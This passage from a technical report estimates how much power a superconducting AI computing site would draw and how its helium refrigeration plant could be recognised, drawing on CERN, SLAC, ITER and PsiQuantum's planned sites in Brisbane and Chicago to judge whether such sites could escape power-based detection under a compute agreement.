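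Kundu and colleagues estimated performance with software that breaks an AI job into steps and works out whether arithmetic or data movement takes longer in each. They had checked the software against real GPUs, but had no superconducting machine to test it on. It predicts that 64 superconducting units would train GPT-style models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s, and would run trained models 9 to 11 times as fast. Each unit has only 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the rest of the gain comes from moving data faster.

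That last part is somewhat doubtful, because the comparison assumes 16 terabytes a second of effective memory bandwidth per unit, while the link to the cold DRAM supplies 0.47. Caches at 4 K could make up some of the difference, but closing it would require them to raise effective bandwidth 34-fold. The scaling below therefore uses peak speeds for both kinds of machine and assumes no advantage for the superconducting one from faster data movement.

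### What the 500 kilowatts covers

imec's 500 kW power figure matters more than any other for detection, but Kundu and colleagues leave its breakdown to future work. The figure is most likely just the electricity needed to remove 1 kW of heat at 4 K, which is a specific power of 500 W/W.

An earlier version of the design supports this reading. In their 2021 talk *Superconducting Digital Computing*, Anna and Quentin Herr, the physicists behind the design, presented the same 20 exaFLOP/s and 1 kW of cold heat, but with 325 kW of electricity. Elsewhere in the talk they used a cooling overhead of 325 W/W, so the 325 kW is only the cold heat multiplied by that overhead. If imec calculated the 2024 figure the same way with a less efficient refrigerator, that figure leaves out the DRAM at 77 K and every computer, switch and disk at room temperature.

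The slides also show that the claimed efficiency depends strongly on the size of the refrigerator. One chart compares a superconducting system with Nvidia's at five sizes, from 10 petaFLOP/s to 100 exaFLOP/s. From the smallest size to the largest, the cooling overhead falls from 5,500 W/W to 250 W/W, and the advantage over Nvidia rises from 7-fold to 160-fold. Multiplying the overhead by the advantage gives about 40,000 at every size. The Herrs were therefore assuming that their circuits give off 40,000 times less heat than Nvidia's for the same work, and that the power used for cooling cancels all but a small part of this gain.

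In *How to Put a Data Center in a Shoebox*, published in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Herr and Herr (2024) wrote that a superconducting computer becomes more efficient than a silicon one at around 10¹⁶ operations a second, and that a superconducting processor would be a hundred times as efficient as the best chips of the day. The advantage is now nearer 25- to 40-fold, because a stack that delivers 20 exaFLOP/s on 500 kW performs 40 teraFLOP/s per watt, while current GPU sites manage between 1 and 1.6.

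### Fifty stacks for a gigawatt

Three sources give roughly the same computing capacity for a gigawatt of current GPUs.

- Epoch AI's 1.02 million H100-equivalents at Abilene, at 0.99 petaFLOP/s each, come to about 1,000 exaFLOP/s in BF16. The campus uses about 1.2 GW.
- SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists Nvidia's GB300 at 2.5 petaFLOP/s and 2.12 kW per chip, "all-in". A gigawatt would run about 472,000 of them and deliver 1,180 exaFLOP/s.
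- Nvidia's specification for a 100 MW site with its newer Rubin GPUs gives 160 exaFLOP/s, or 1,600 for a gigawatt.

The Rubin number may need halving. Chip makers sometimes count "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and this doubles the advertised speed. Nvidia's figure for a rack of 72 GB300s is 360 petaFLOP/s, exactly twice what SemiAnalysis's dense figure implies. If the Rubin specification counts the same way, the dense total would be 800 exaFLOP/s. imec's 20 exaFLOP/s is a dense figure, so the comparison has to use dense figures for the GPUs as well. A round 1,000 exaFLOP/s is a reasonable value for a gigawatt campus, and the rest of the calculation follows from it:

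Number of stacks = 1,000 exaFLOP/s ÷ 20 exaFLOP/s = 50

Electricity = 50 × 500 kW = 25 MW

Heat at 4 K = 50 × 1 kW = 50 kW

imec suggests cooling a system of this kind with a commercial refrigerator the size of three server racks, but an operator with 50 stacks in one place could build a central helium plant instead. At 250 W/W, such a plant would remove 50 kW of heat with 12.5 MW of electricity. One kilowatt per stack is probably too low, however, for reasons that come up below. A cautious upper figure assumes that the plant uses the full 25 MW, in which case it could remove 100 kW. CERN already runs helium refrigeration on this scale.

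### Snowcap's claim, and a more pessimistic one

The start-up Snowcap Compute makes a more modest claim. According to Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025), it expects about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips of mid-2025, after counting the electricity for cooling. Anna and Quentin Herr left imec to help found Snowcap and are its chief scientist and chief technology officer, so this claim is not independent support for imec's numbers.

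Snowcap Compute has yet to show that its chips work. At its launch, the company said it had already solved the main engineering problems, including scaling and compatibility with chip factories. That claim is hard to reconcile with the density imec had reached more than a year later. Flaherty's *Snowcap raises $23m for super cooled computing* described the milestone for the end of 2026 as test chips made with customers, which would then need a good deal of validation. Reuters reported that full systems would come later. In early December 2026, there appeared to be no press report of a finished chip. Even if a basic test chip arrives on time, it will provide little evidence of how much electricity a whole data centre would use.

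The table below applies four published efficiency claims, and a tenfold gain as a pessimistic case, to the same 1,000 exaFLOP/s. The cold heat is the most that a 250 W/W plant could remove if it used all the electricity. The last column gives the capacity that would fit under 10 MW. All results are this report's own estimates.

| Assumption | Gain over current GPUs | Electricity for 1,000 exaFLOP/s | Maximum heat at 4.5 K | H100-equivalents at 10 MW |
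|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herr and Herr (2024), headline claim | 100 | 10 MW | 40 kW | 1,000,000 |
| Herr and Herr (2021), 325 kW per stack | 62 | 16 MW | 65 kW | 620,000 |
| imec (2024), 500 kW per stack | 40 | 25 MW | 100 kW | 400,000 |
| Reuters on Snowcap's claim | 25 | 40 MW | 160 kW | 250,000 |
| Pessimistic case | 10 | 100 MW | 400 kW | 100,000 |

A full gigawatt campus would drop to 10 MW only under the headline claim, which is based on a comparison with older chips. In every other case, a superconducting Abilene would use enough electricity to count as a large data centre by the usual standard.

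These results compare superconducting hardware that is years away with GPUs on sale now. If GPUs keep getting 1.6 times more efficient every year, as in the trend Scher and Thiergart cite, a 25-fold lead shrinks to tenfold in two years and disappears in about seven. A gigawatt of GPUs in 2031 would deliver around 10,000 exaFLOP/s, and matching it with imec's 2024 design would take over 500 stacks and about 260 MW. If an agreement capped computing capacity at a fixed number, GPU progress would not change how much power a superconducting facility needed to reach the cap. Imec's design would still deliver 1,000 exaFLOP/s from 25 MW.

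### Could the cold part give off more heat?

The estimate of 1 kW per stack can be roughly checked from the physics. Twenty exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁹ multiply-and-add steps a second, since each step counts as two operations. imec puts the energy of one junction switching at 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. If all 8,000 junctions in a multiplying circuit switched once per step, the result would be:

10¹⁹ × 8,000 × 2 × 10⁻²⁰ J = 1,600 watts

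So 1 kW is about right for the arithmetic alone, provided no more than about 60% of the junctions switch at each step. It leaves nothing for the caches, the switches between processors, losses in the power supply, or heat that leaks in along cables and supports. Doubling it to 2 kW per stack seems a sensible allowance for these, and gives the 100 kW in the imec row of the table.

The switching energy is uncertain. imec's earlier figure corresponds to a critical current of about 10 microamperes, a tenth of the current in the worked example near the start of this report. Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil give 0.2 attojoules, ten times imec's earlier figure, which may be a mistake or may describe a larger junction. If the higher value applied to the whole machine, 50 stacks would give off 800 kW and a helium plant would need 200 MW to cool them. The site would be only five times as efficient as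 a GPU campus and easy to find by its power supply.

Herr and Herr's slides contain another large discrepancy. One slide matches a three-rack cooler with 1 kW of cold capacity to 1 exaFLOP/s, while a later one matches the same cold capacity to 20 exaFLOP/s. The two figures may refer to different generations of chip or different kinds of arithmetic. Both discrepancies would make the plant bigger, as would most other doubts about the design. It is hard to find a credible reason why the plant would be much smaller than imec's projection.

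### The memory and the room-temperature equipment

Cold DRAM could add substantially to the site's electricity use. Each blade exchanges up to 30 terabytes, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, a second with its memory. Kundu and colleagues give about 1 picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) for moving a bit over ordinary copper wiring. At that rate the traffic produces 240 watts of heat per blade, 24 kW per stack and 1.2 MW for all 50 stacks. A refrigerator at 77 K needs at least 3 watts of electricity per watt of heat, and about 10 if it reaches 30% of the Carnot efficiency. At 10 watts per watt, the memory traffic and its cooling would add some 13 MW, about half of imec's figure for the processors.

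This is a rough estimate. Reading the memory cells would add 66 MW at an illustrative 5 picojoules per bit. However, the same paper's table of wires lists 30,000 wires at 1 gigabit a second each, for a total of 30 terabits a second, not 30 terabytes. With the slower link, the 1-picojoule estimate falls below 2 MW, but the processors would spend more time waiting for data.

The design is also short of memory. Fifty stacks with 2 terabytes per board would hold 10 petabytes. Nvidia's 100 MW Rubin site has 12 petabytes attached directly to its GPUs, or 75 petabytes for every 1,000 exaFLOP/s. An operator who needed more could add DRAM at 77 K, which would require a larger refrigerator, or keep the data in ordinary servers nearby. The servers would be simpler and would make the site look more like any other data centre.

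Other equipment would stay at room temperature in any version of the design. Storage would hold training data and saved copies of the model. Host computers would prepare jobs, feed data to the stacks and collect the results. Switches and optical fibre would connect the stacks to each other and to outside networks. All of this equipment would need conventional air or liquid cooling, and the operator would want batteries and diesel generators to keep at least this part running through a power cut.

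Epoch AI attributes about 12% of IT power at GPU sites to switches and management computers outside the servers, or roughly 100 MW at Abilene. A superconducting machine would do much of its switching inside the cold stack, so most of that equipment might disappear. But if room-temperature equipment still drew a tenth of the campus's original power, the whole site could be at most ten times as efficient, however good the superconducting processors were, so the tenfold case in the table is less pessimistic than it looks. If room-temperature equipment drew only a hundredth, it would add about 10 MW to imec's 25 MW.

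From above, a superconducting equivalent of Abilene would probably look like a data centre of a few tens of megawatts, with a substation, a row of generators and some chillers, next to an industrial refrigeration plant. Analysts could recognise the data centre from features they already look for, but would probably underestimate its computing capacity.

### How much computing fits under 10 megawatts

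An operator could break a limit on AI training with less computing than a gigawatt campus provides. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of about 10 MW corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents of GPUs. With imec's 2024 figures, 20 superconducting stacks would use 10 MW and provide about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or two-fifths of Abilene's computing. Snowcap's claimed gain would give 250,000. Even the tenfold case, a fairly disappointing result for superconducting technology, would give 100,000, ten times as much computing as can stay below the threshold now.

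Commercial operators would not necessarily build such small sites. Michael Lafferty, Snowcap's chief executive, told Reuters that "performance sells" while efficiency is only nice to have. A company with a gigawatt connection would have good reason to use all of it for faster machines. Sites below 10 MW would more likely belong to operators who could not get more power or had a reason to stay small. To cool 20 of imec's stacks, these sites would have to remove 20 to 40 kW of heat at about 4.5 K.

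## CERN's helium plants: what refrigeration on that scale looks like

The world's largest helium refrigeration system cools the superconducting magnets that steer proton beams around CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. It provides 144 kW of cooling at 4.5 K, somewhat more than the 100 kW that a superconducting equivalent of Abilene might need. SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California has a 36 kW system, about the size that a superconducting site just below 10 MW would need. Both laboratories have published detailed descriptions of their equipment.

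### Eight refrigerators at five sites

The LHC has eight sectors, each with its own helium plant. CERN Courier's *The challenge of keeping cool* (2013) describes each plant as a pair of machines. The first is a refrigerator with a capacity equivalent to 18 kW at 4.5 K, and it is the only one of the two that superconducting logic would need. The second takes helium from the first and cools it to 1.8 K, because the magnets perform much better at that temperature.

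The plants stand at five of the access points around the ring. According to *Cryogenic system* (2008), a chapter of the collider's official description, three of these sites have two plants and the other two have one. The designers put as much equipment as they could above ground to avoid more digging. Electrical substations, compressors, storage tanks, cooling towers and the main cold boxes are at ground level. The 1.8 K units and some smaller cold boxes are in caverns near the magnets.

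The whole system has 64 screw compressors and 74 turbines, according to Delikaris, Brodzinski and colleagues in *The LHC Cryogenic Operation Availability Results from the First Physics Run*. CERN Courier gives the weight of a main cold box as 60 tonnes, while Schaeffer (2020), in *Upgrades yield increased cryogenic power at Large Hadron Collider*, describes one on the surface as about 6 metres long and 3 metres in diameter. These are probably different models, because a 60-tonne vessel of that size would be denser than water, which is unlikely for a vacuum tank full of hollow heat exchangers. Four of the refrigerators came from CERN's previous collider and have cold boxes split into an upper and a lower part, while the four newer ones have a single large box.

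### Measured efficiency

Claudet reports in *LHC Cryogenics design and operation* that one 18 kW refrigerator uses 4.2 MW of electricity, a specific power of about 230 W/W, or 28 to 29% of the Carnot efficiency. CERN had good reason to measure this carefully because it chose suppliers on the purchase price plus the cost of ten years' electricity, and the two were similar. It measured each refrigerator's performance before accepting it, then raised or lowered the supplier's payment according to the result.

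Published figures for the system's total electricity use range from 25 to 40 MW because they measure different things. CERN Courier gives 32 MW for 144 kW of cooling, or 222 W of electricity per watt of cooling. Claudet's 40 MW is the installed power, including the 1.8 K units. CERN's *P18* supports that figure. It lists 4.5 MW for the refrigerator at one site and 0.4 MW for its 1.8 K unit, or about 39 MW for eight such plants. The system used about 25 MW in the collider's early years. The beams produced less heat than the designers had allowed for, and CERN found that one refrigerator could often serve two sectors.

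SLAC's newer machines are about as efficient. *First-Year Operation Overview of the SLAC LCLS-II Cryoplant* (Fauve, Apte and colleagues, 2025) reports that a refrigerator that also provides 18 kW of cooling draws 4.0 MW, or 222 W/W. The plant also uses 5,000 kg of liquid nitrogen a day to pre-cool its helium, and the 4.0 MW excludes the electricity a supplier used to make that nitrogen. At 230 W/W, a 100 kW plant would need 23 MW, close to the 25 MW that imec's figures imply for a superconducting version of Abilene.

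### What stands on the surface

No single LHC site has more than 36 kW of cooling, so none of them looks quite like a 100 kW plant. ITER, an international fusion experiment in southern France, is a better model because its three refrigerators provide 75 kW in one place. Assystem, an engineering company that worked on the project, gives the building's dimensions as 120 by 45 by 20 metres, with another 2,600 square metres of outdoor storage. SLAC's two refrigerators share a building 75 metres long, 25 wide and 11 high, according to *LCLS-II Helium Refrigeration System* (Fauve, 2023).

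Scaling up from SLAC's floor area gives about 5,300 square metres for a 100 kW plant. Scaling from ITER's gives 7,200, but that building also contains equipment for making liquid nitrogen. Either way, the refrigeration building would be far larger than the superconducting processors, which in imec's design fit into 50 stacks, each the size of a shoebox.

The table lists the main equipment. SLAC's sizes come from Fauve and those of an LHC site from CERN. ITER's come from Assystem, Fusion for Energy's *ITER Cryoplant commissioning to start*, and Air Liquide (2018), the French company that built the refrigerators. The last two columns are judgements based on the size and position of the equipment.

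| Equipment | Published sizes | Outdoors? | What would show it | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | SLAC: four 10 MVA transformers for two refrigerators | Usually | Satellite photographs, utility records | Factories, data centres |
| Compressor hall | SLAC: 12 compressors of up to 1.8 MW each; ITER: 18 helium compressors in a 3,400 m² hall | No | Satellite photographs show the building; construction photographs or permits might show the machines | Air separation plants, chemical works |
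| Cold boxes | LHC: 60 tonnes; ITER: three, each 20 m long and 120 tonnes | Sometimes | Satellite photographs if outdoors; delivery or planning records if not | Hydrogen liquefiers |
| Helium gas tanks | SLAC: six of 110 m³; ITER: six of 400 m³, each 24 m tall; one LHC site: 3,000 m³ in total | Yes | Satellite photographs, with shadows to give the height | Propane depots, chemical works |
| Liquid helium tanks | SLAC: two of 10 m³; one LHC site: 240 m³ | Usually | Satellite photographs | Any site that stores liquefied gas |
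| Liquid nitrogen tanks | SLAC: two of 80 m³; one LHC site: 100 m³ | Yes | Satellite photographs, delivery lorries | Hospitals, food factories, steelworks |
| Cooling towers | SLAC: five, including a spare, for about 10 MW | Yes | Satellite photographs, thermal images, vapour | Data centres, factories, large offices |

The helium gas tanks are the easiest of these to recognise. At their usual pressure of 20 bar, helium takes up nearly 40 times as much space as liquid helium. The LHC's larger tanks hold 250 cubic metres each (van Weelderen, 2007, *Overview of the LHC cryogenic system*), so 3,000 cubic metres requires about a dozen.

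However, tank volume is a poor guide to cooling power. SLAC has about 18 cubic metres of gas storage for each kilowatt of cooling, ITER has 32, and the single-plant LHC site has 167. The volume depends mainly on how much helium the operator may need to store, which might be little for a computer.

The cooling towers would be modest by data-centre standards. Each of the seven towers at Google's Omaha building can remove about 30 MW, so one could cool a 100 kW helium plant.

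### Plants that look similar

Air separation plants are the most common industrial sites with this mixture of equipment. They cool air until it liquefies, then distil it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon, using large compressors, cooling towers and insulated tanks. Distillation needs height, so their cold boxes are usually towers tens of metres tall. A helium cold box has no distillation column and often lies on its side. This difference would help distinguish the two kinds of plant in a photograph, but only if the cold box were outdoors.

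At ITER, nitrogen and helium equipment stand side by side. Fusion for Energy's *Europe's liquid nitrogen plant shows its cooling power* (2026) describes a nitrogen refrigeration plant with its own compressors, cold boxes and 26-metre-tall storage tanks. The helium gas tanks are 24 metres tall. An analyst with only an overhead image would find it hard to tell the nitrogen tanks from the helium tanks.

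Hydrogen liquefiers are the facilities that most resemble helium plants. They work at about 20 K and also use turbines, vacuum-insulated cold boxes and often liquid nitrogen. But hydrogen burns easily, so operators leave wide gaps between tanks and buildings and usually install a flare or a tall vent. Helium plants need neither precaution because helium is inert.

Plants that make liquefied natural gas (LNG) also have compressors and insulated tanks, though generally on a larger scale. An article on LNG plants by the motor manufacturer TMEIC (2019) shows an 18 MW compressor motor, ten times as powerful as SLAC's biggest helium compressor. An LNG plant also needs a gas supply and a way to ship its product. Chemical works can also have rows of pressurised tanks, but they normally have distillation columns and loading bays as well.

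An analyst could therefore rule out many alternatives by noticing what a site lacked. Compressors, cooling towers and gas tanks with no flare, pipeline, tall column or loading bay would be unusual, especially next to a row of backup generators. The apparent absence of a feature is fairly weak evidence, since a wall, a roof or a poor image could hide it. There appears to be no published test of whether analysts can pick out helium plants from a sample of industrial sites.

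### Heat shows how hard the compressors are working

A helium plant's compressors produce nearly all the heat that reaches its cooling towers, and a computer cooled by the plant would contribute only about 0.4%. According to Claudet, the compressor oil in an LHC refrigerator carries away up to 3 MW of heat, and the helium coolers remove a few hundred kilowatts more.

In a thermal image, the cold part of the plant looks much like any other steel tank because insulation keeps the cold box's outer wall close to the temperature of the surrounding air. An analyst who measured 23 MW of heat could divide by 230 and estimate 100 kW of cooling. The analyst would first have to establish that the compressors circulated helium, because an air separation plant using the same power would give off the same amount of heat.

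Compressors produce much of a cryogenic plant's heat, as the cooling water at SLAC shows. *LCLS-II Cryoplant Cooling Water System* (2025) describes a system that can supply 2,000 cubic metres an hour, most of it for compressors with a combined power of about 9 MW. In cold weather, signs of this heat can be visible without special equipment. When ITER began producing liquid helium, its compressors became the site's main source of heat, and ITER's *Liquid helium production has started* describes vapour rising from the cooling cells on cold mornings.

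A thermal image records the load at one moment, which may be far below the plant's capacity. According to CERN's *Ongoing upgrades on the road to HiLumi*, CERN has been warming the LHC to room temperature since 29 June 2026, and the collider is due to stay off until summer 2030. During that time, according to heise's *Large Hadron Collider*, equipment at Point 8, one of the sites with two refrigerators, should still supply between 1 and 5 MW of heat to a nearby town. An observer who judged the site only by its heat during the shutdown would badly underestimate its capacity.

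Some facilities also reuse part of their heat instead of releasing it all through cooling towers. At Point 8, CERN passes hot water through two 5 MW heat exchangers that feed the heating network of Ferney-Voltaire. ITER's *Along skid row* (2017) describes plans to recover about 12 MW from compressors to heat other buildings. The European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron research centre in Sweden, aims to recover at least half of its waste heat, according to Physics World. Heat recovery on this scale makes the towers a less reliable measure of power, though a contract to heat a town would itself be good evidence of a large, steady heat source.

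### Noise and vibration

Helium compressors are loud. The Superconducting Magnet Division's *Noise Level Matrix* (2003) lists measurements from November 2002 of 94 to 101 decibels inside a compressor building at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and 76.5 to 92 decibels outside with the doors closed. The loudest spot outdoors was beside the ventilation louvres.

Sound from a small source falls by 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. If the 92 decibels applied about a metre from the louvres, the level would be 52 decibels at 100 metres and 32 at a kilometre, ignoring absorption by the air and ground. Tavian (2019) gives the night-time background near one LHC site as 28.5 decibels, so a listener might just hear an unprotected compressor building from a kilometre away on a quiet night. This estimate is rough because a large building does not behave like a small source, and hills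 or walls can block the sound. When CERN modelled the noise around two LHC sites in preparation for new buildings, the results differed from reality by 35 decibels at some points (Goestchel 2017, *HL-LHC buildings*).

Soundproofing greatly reduces the noise from a helium plant. According to CERN Courier, CERN has put the compressors, cooling towers and other noisy machinery for its new plants in reinforced concrete buildings, and the cold boxes in lighter steel-framed ones. CERN reports night-time levels close to or below 45 decibels at the boundary of most of its sites. Conventional data centres can be louder. Epsilon Associates' *Reference Sound Level Report* (2026) cites a site requirement of 65 decibels for a planned data centre in Indianapolis.

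Loudness alone would therefore not distinguish a helium plant from a data centre or a substation. More detailed recordings can sometimes identify a particular machine. CERN installed continuous noise monitoring at one LHC site and used it to trace excess noise to a chiller with a faulty compressor. But CERN could compare the sound with its own records of which machines were running, which an outside observer would not have.

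Compressors also shake the ground beneath them. CERN records vibrations of up to 1,000 cycles a second on its compressors and their motors to catch mechanical faults early (Pirotte 2016, *Vibration monitoring of the rotating machines of the CERN cryogenic systems*). The sensors are on the machines, so they do not measure how far the vibration travels. Measurements from outside a helium plant's fence are hard to find.

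ITER mounted each of its 25-tonne compressors on a concrete pad four metres high, separated from the surrounding floor. Fusion for Energy's *The Cryoplant Buildings stand ready to cool ITER* explains that this protects other equipment on the site from vibration. It should also weaken any signal that reaches a distant seismometer. Even a clear signal would be ambiguous, since large motors in LNG plants and factories vibrate too. Noise and vibration seem more useful for checking whether a known plant is running than for finding an unknown one.

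### How many large plants exist?

Helium plants above about 10 kW at 4.5 K are rare. Public descriptions of five laboratories account for 15 refrigerators of that size.

| Laboratory | Refrigerators and capacity at 4.5 K | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, Switzerland and France | Eight of 18 kW | Running since 2007; collider off from 2026 to 2030 | Magnets of a particle collider |
| ITER, France | Three of 25 kW | Commissioned in 2025 and 2026 | Magnets and vacuum pumps of a fusion reactor |
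| SLAC, United States | Two of 18 kW | Commissioned in 2021 and 2023 | Electron accelerator for an X-ray laser |
| Jefferson Lab, United States | One of about 18 kW (estimate) | 2010s | Electron accelerator |
| ESS, Sweden | One of about 13 kW (estimate) | Largely installed and tested by October 2025 | Proton accelerator for a neutron source |

The Jefferson Lab estimate assumes that the lab's second plant is about as powerful as SLAC's, because SLAC's designers based their plant on it. The ESS estimate is the maximum electricity use that Hees, Jurns and colleagues expected, 3 MW, divided by 230 W/W. The date for ESS comes from *Cryogenics at the ESS* (2025), and the date for ITER comes from Air Liquide.

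This list is incomplete. CERN is installing new refrigerators at two more LHC sites, where the first six compressor units arrived in September 2025, according to CERN's *Long Shutdown 3 incoming*. Claudet's comparison of large refrigerators also includes several older plants, such as those for the RHIC collider at Brookhaven and HERA in Hamburg. Plants of similar size are running or being built at other accelerators in Europe, Asia and the United States. A full count might be 20 to 40 refrigerators at fewer than 20 sites, but this is little more than an informed guess. It excludes the liquefiers that helium producers run at gas fields, which use much of the same machinery.

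Even the high end of that range is well below the hundreds of data centres above 10 MW, so analysts could check every known helium plant individually. All five laboratories in the table are public research institutions with well-documented uses for the cold, so a new plant of this size with no such explanation would deserve attention. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, plans a plant of this size for a computing site in Brisbane. The count covers only plants that their owners have described publicly, so it excludes any secret ones.

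Large helium plants may also become more common. *国产超流氦系统首次实现2K温区千瓦级制冷* (陆, 2026) reported in October that a Chinese research institute had reached 1 kW of cooling at 2 K, the most so far for a Chinese-built system of its kind. Each of SLAC's plants can deliver either 4 kW at 2 K or 18 kW at 4.5 K. By the same ratio, the Chinese system would provide about 4.5 kW at 4.5 K, which is below the 10 kW threshold. The institute developed the system for a neutron source. It also plans a range of compressors for systems of up to several kilowatts at 2 K, and the larger systems would exceed the threshold.

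### What an accelerator has that a computer would not

Much of the LHC's refrigeration equipment exists because the collider is so long. Each plant has to send helium along 3.3 kilometres of tunnel and bring it back with a temperature change of less than 0.1 K. The pipework runs beside the magnets for almost the whole ring and has 310 service modules with valves and heat exchangers. Superconducting processors could stand a few metres from the cold box, so one building could house everything. At ITER, the helium crosses to the reactor through a covered bridge 130 metres long and 13 metres above the ground, which is easy to see from outside, but a computing site would have little reason to build one.

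The magnets also have a total cold mass of about 36,000 tonnes. Cooling one 4,500-tonne sector from room temperature takes just under a month and needs a separate 600 kW liquid-nitrogen cooler. A superconducting computer would have far less material to cool, so it probably wouldn't need this extra cooler or its nitrogen deliveries.

A lighter machine would also hold less helium. Van Weelderen estimates that the magnets and the main supply pipe contain 88% of the LHC's helium, and the refrigeration plants only 5%. Each LHC site also keeps four 250-cubic-metre tanks ready for a quench, when magnets suddenly lose their superconductivity and the heat boils off the helium around them. A computer stores far less energy and would not need such a large reserve. A computing site with the same cooling power could have a much shorter row of gas tanks, which is one of the best visual clues at CERN.

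The LHC's refrigerators also deliver most of their cooling at temperatures other than 4.5 K. One of the busier sectors is designed for 33 kW at 50 to 75 K, 7.7 kW at 4.6 to 20 K, 2.4 kW at 1.9 K and only 300 watts at 4.5 K itself. The "18 kW at 4.5 K" rating converts these loads to a single equivalent figure so that engineers can compare refrigerators. A superconducting computer would need most of its cooling at about 4.5 K, and imec's design also needs some at 77 K for memory. That would change the heat exchangers and turbines inside the cold box, but the compressors would still use about the same amount of electricity.

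A commercial computing site might need some equipment that accelerators lack. SLAC's first plant was available for 88% of its first 860 or so days of operation. Electrical power problems caused 76 of the lost days, and Fauve and colleagues report that the laboratory is looking into backup power. They warn that the accelerator could lose its liquid helium within 5 to 10 hours of a failure. A company training AI models would probably want better reliability, which could mean a spare refrigerator and enough generators to run at least some of the compressors. Backing up all the compressors at a 100 kW plant would take about 23 MW of generators, which would look from above like those at an ordinary data centre.

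## PsiQuantum in Brisbane: a computing site with an industrial helium plant

The closest real project to a superconducting AI site is the quantum computer that PsiQuantum, of Palo Alto, California, is building north of Brisbane. Linde is making the helium plant that will cool it. Like a site built around imec's design, it would be a commercial computing facility with industrial refrigeration at about 4 K.

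Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. They should be far faster than any conventional machine for some problems, such as simulating molecules, but they do not replace the processors that train AI models. PsiQuantum's qubits are photons, which travel through silicon chips. The photons do not need to be cold, but the detectors that register them work at the temperature of liquid helium. PsiQuantum can therefore use the same kind of refrigerator as a particle accelerator. Many rival designs have to stay within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, which a helium plant cannot reach on its own.

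### A trial on an accelerator's refrigerator

Before ordering its own helium plant, PsiQuantum arranged to share SLAC's. *Quantum computer cryogenic cooling system* (Roveta, 2025) describes the equipment that the engineering firm Criotec Impianti supplied for this under a 2023 contract. An insulated line about 70 metres long carries liquid helium and liquid nitrogen from SLAC's existing supply to a valve box, which feeds a test chamber holding PsiQuantum's hardware. Other pipes take the used gas outside, where simple fanless heaters warm it. The valve box had passed its factory tests by May 2025.

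Little of this would show in a satellite photograph, because SLAC's compressors, tanks and cooling towers were already there and were known to serve an accelerator. An analyst who had identified the plant correctly would have had no reason to look again when a computing company connected to it. The partnership became public because PsiQuantum announced it.

### The Brisbane order and the move to Petrie

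On 30 April 2024 the Queensland Government (2024) announced that it and the Australian government would invest almost A$1 billion in PsiQuantum. The company chose a site beside Brisbane Airport and ordered the helium plant late that year. Linde Engineering (2025) announced the agreement on 8 May 2025 and described the plant as one of the largest ever built for a quantum computer. The plant will cool tens of thousands of photonic chips.

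Neither company's announcement of the contract gave the plant's cooling capacity. Nundah News' *Quantum Cooling Facility to Power Computer Project Near Brisbane Airport*, a local report from the same week, put the plant's area at 3,437 square metres and compared it to a supermarket. The figure is probably less precise than it looks, because it matches a round 37,000 square feet. Scaling from the floor areas of the SLAC and ITER buildings would give a capacity of roughly 50 to 65 kW. But Choose Brisbane's *A quantum leap for Brisbane* (2025), based on an interview with PsiQuantum's technical director in Australia, describes the plant as comparable to SLAC's, which has two 18 kW refrigerators. The reported area may include outdoor equipment or space for expansion. An estimate of 18 to 36 kW seems safer, and would mean about 4 to 8 MW of electricity.

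The airport design consisted of an office building, halls for more than a hundred refrigerated cabinets of chips, and the helium plant. Brisbane Development's *Inside PsiQuantum’s $1 Billion Plan* adds that insulated lines would run from the plant to the halls, and that the site would need a high-capacity power connection and equipment for releasing heat. Accelerator laboratories have similar infrastructure.

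A planning file should have provided much more detail. Building on the airport's land required a Major Development Plan, which the airport had to release for public comment before submitting it to the federal government, but the plan never reached public comment. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) include talking points, apparently written by PsiQuantum for officials facing questions in the Senate, that describe the plan as hundreds of pages of investigations and findings. In December 2025 officials told senators that the comment period had not begun. By February 2026 the talking points included a warning that a project of this scale always has a "plan B, C, and D", and the site was still vacant, according to Nundah News' *$940M Quantum Computer Project at Brisbane Airport Faces Delays* (2026).

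On 21 May 2026 PsiQuantum (2026) announced that it was moving the project to Moreton Bay Central, a development precinct on the site of a former paper mill at Petrie. Capital Brief's *PsiQuantum dumps Brisbane Airport plan in favour of new site* puts the new site 28 kilometres from the airport and mentions engineering and technical difficulties at the old one. PsiQuantum said that the new site already had the power and utility connections the project needed, left over from the mill. According to PsiQuantum (2026), construction formally started on 18 June, and the helium plant should arrive in the second half of 2027. The company will test the plant before installing any cabinets. In December 2026 the Petrie site is therefore at an early stage of construction, and its most distinctive equipment is still at the manufacturer. A public planning file for the plant at Petrie is hard to find.

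### Chicago's paper trail

PsiQuantum's other large site is in the Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park (IQMP), a state-backed campus on the grounds of the former South Works steel mill in Chicago. Outsiders can learn much more about the refrigeration there because a public university is paying for it.

The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Purchase Recommendations for Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park, LLC* (2024) names Linde's Swiss subsidiary as the supplier, chosen through a tender that opened in August 2024. It prices two helium refrigeration systems, "Cryoplant A" and "Cryoplant IL", at $77 million and lists the date of each instalment up to October 2026. Another $22 million covers auxiliary equipment, construction, gases and spare parts. It also approves a deposit for an on-site substation able to supply 350 MW.

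According to a press release from Cook County, which contributed $20 million, Cryoplant A was on an 18-month delivery schedule from November 2024, so it was due in about May 2026. There appears to be no public confirmation that it has arrived, and construction has fallen behind that schedule. In July 2026 the University of Illinois System was still approving preliminary work on the National Quantum Facility, which will house the park's cryogenic plant. IQMP's *Board of Managers Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in April managers expected the park's facilities to be complete in the 2029 fiscal year.

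PsiQuantum's own building is further along. ENR's *Nation's Largest Quantum Computing Hub Breaks Ground* reported a groundbreaking on 30 September 2025 for an 80,000-square-foot building (about 7,400 square metres), with the first phase due for completion in 2027. In September 2026, CBS News' *South Chicago business hopes new quantum computing campus brings growth to neighborhood* reported that construction was continuing. PsiQuantum intends to start there with an intermediate-scale test system and add the full-size computer later.

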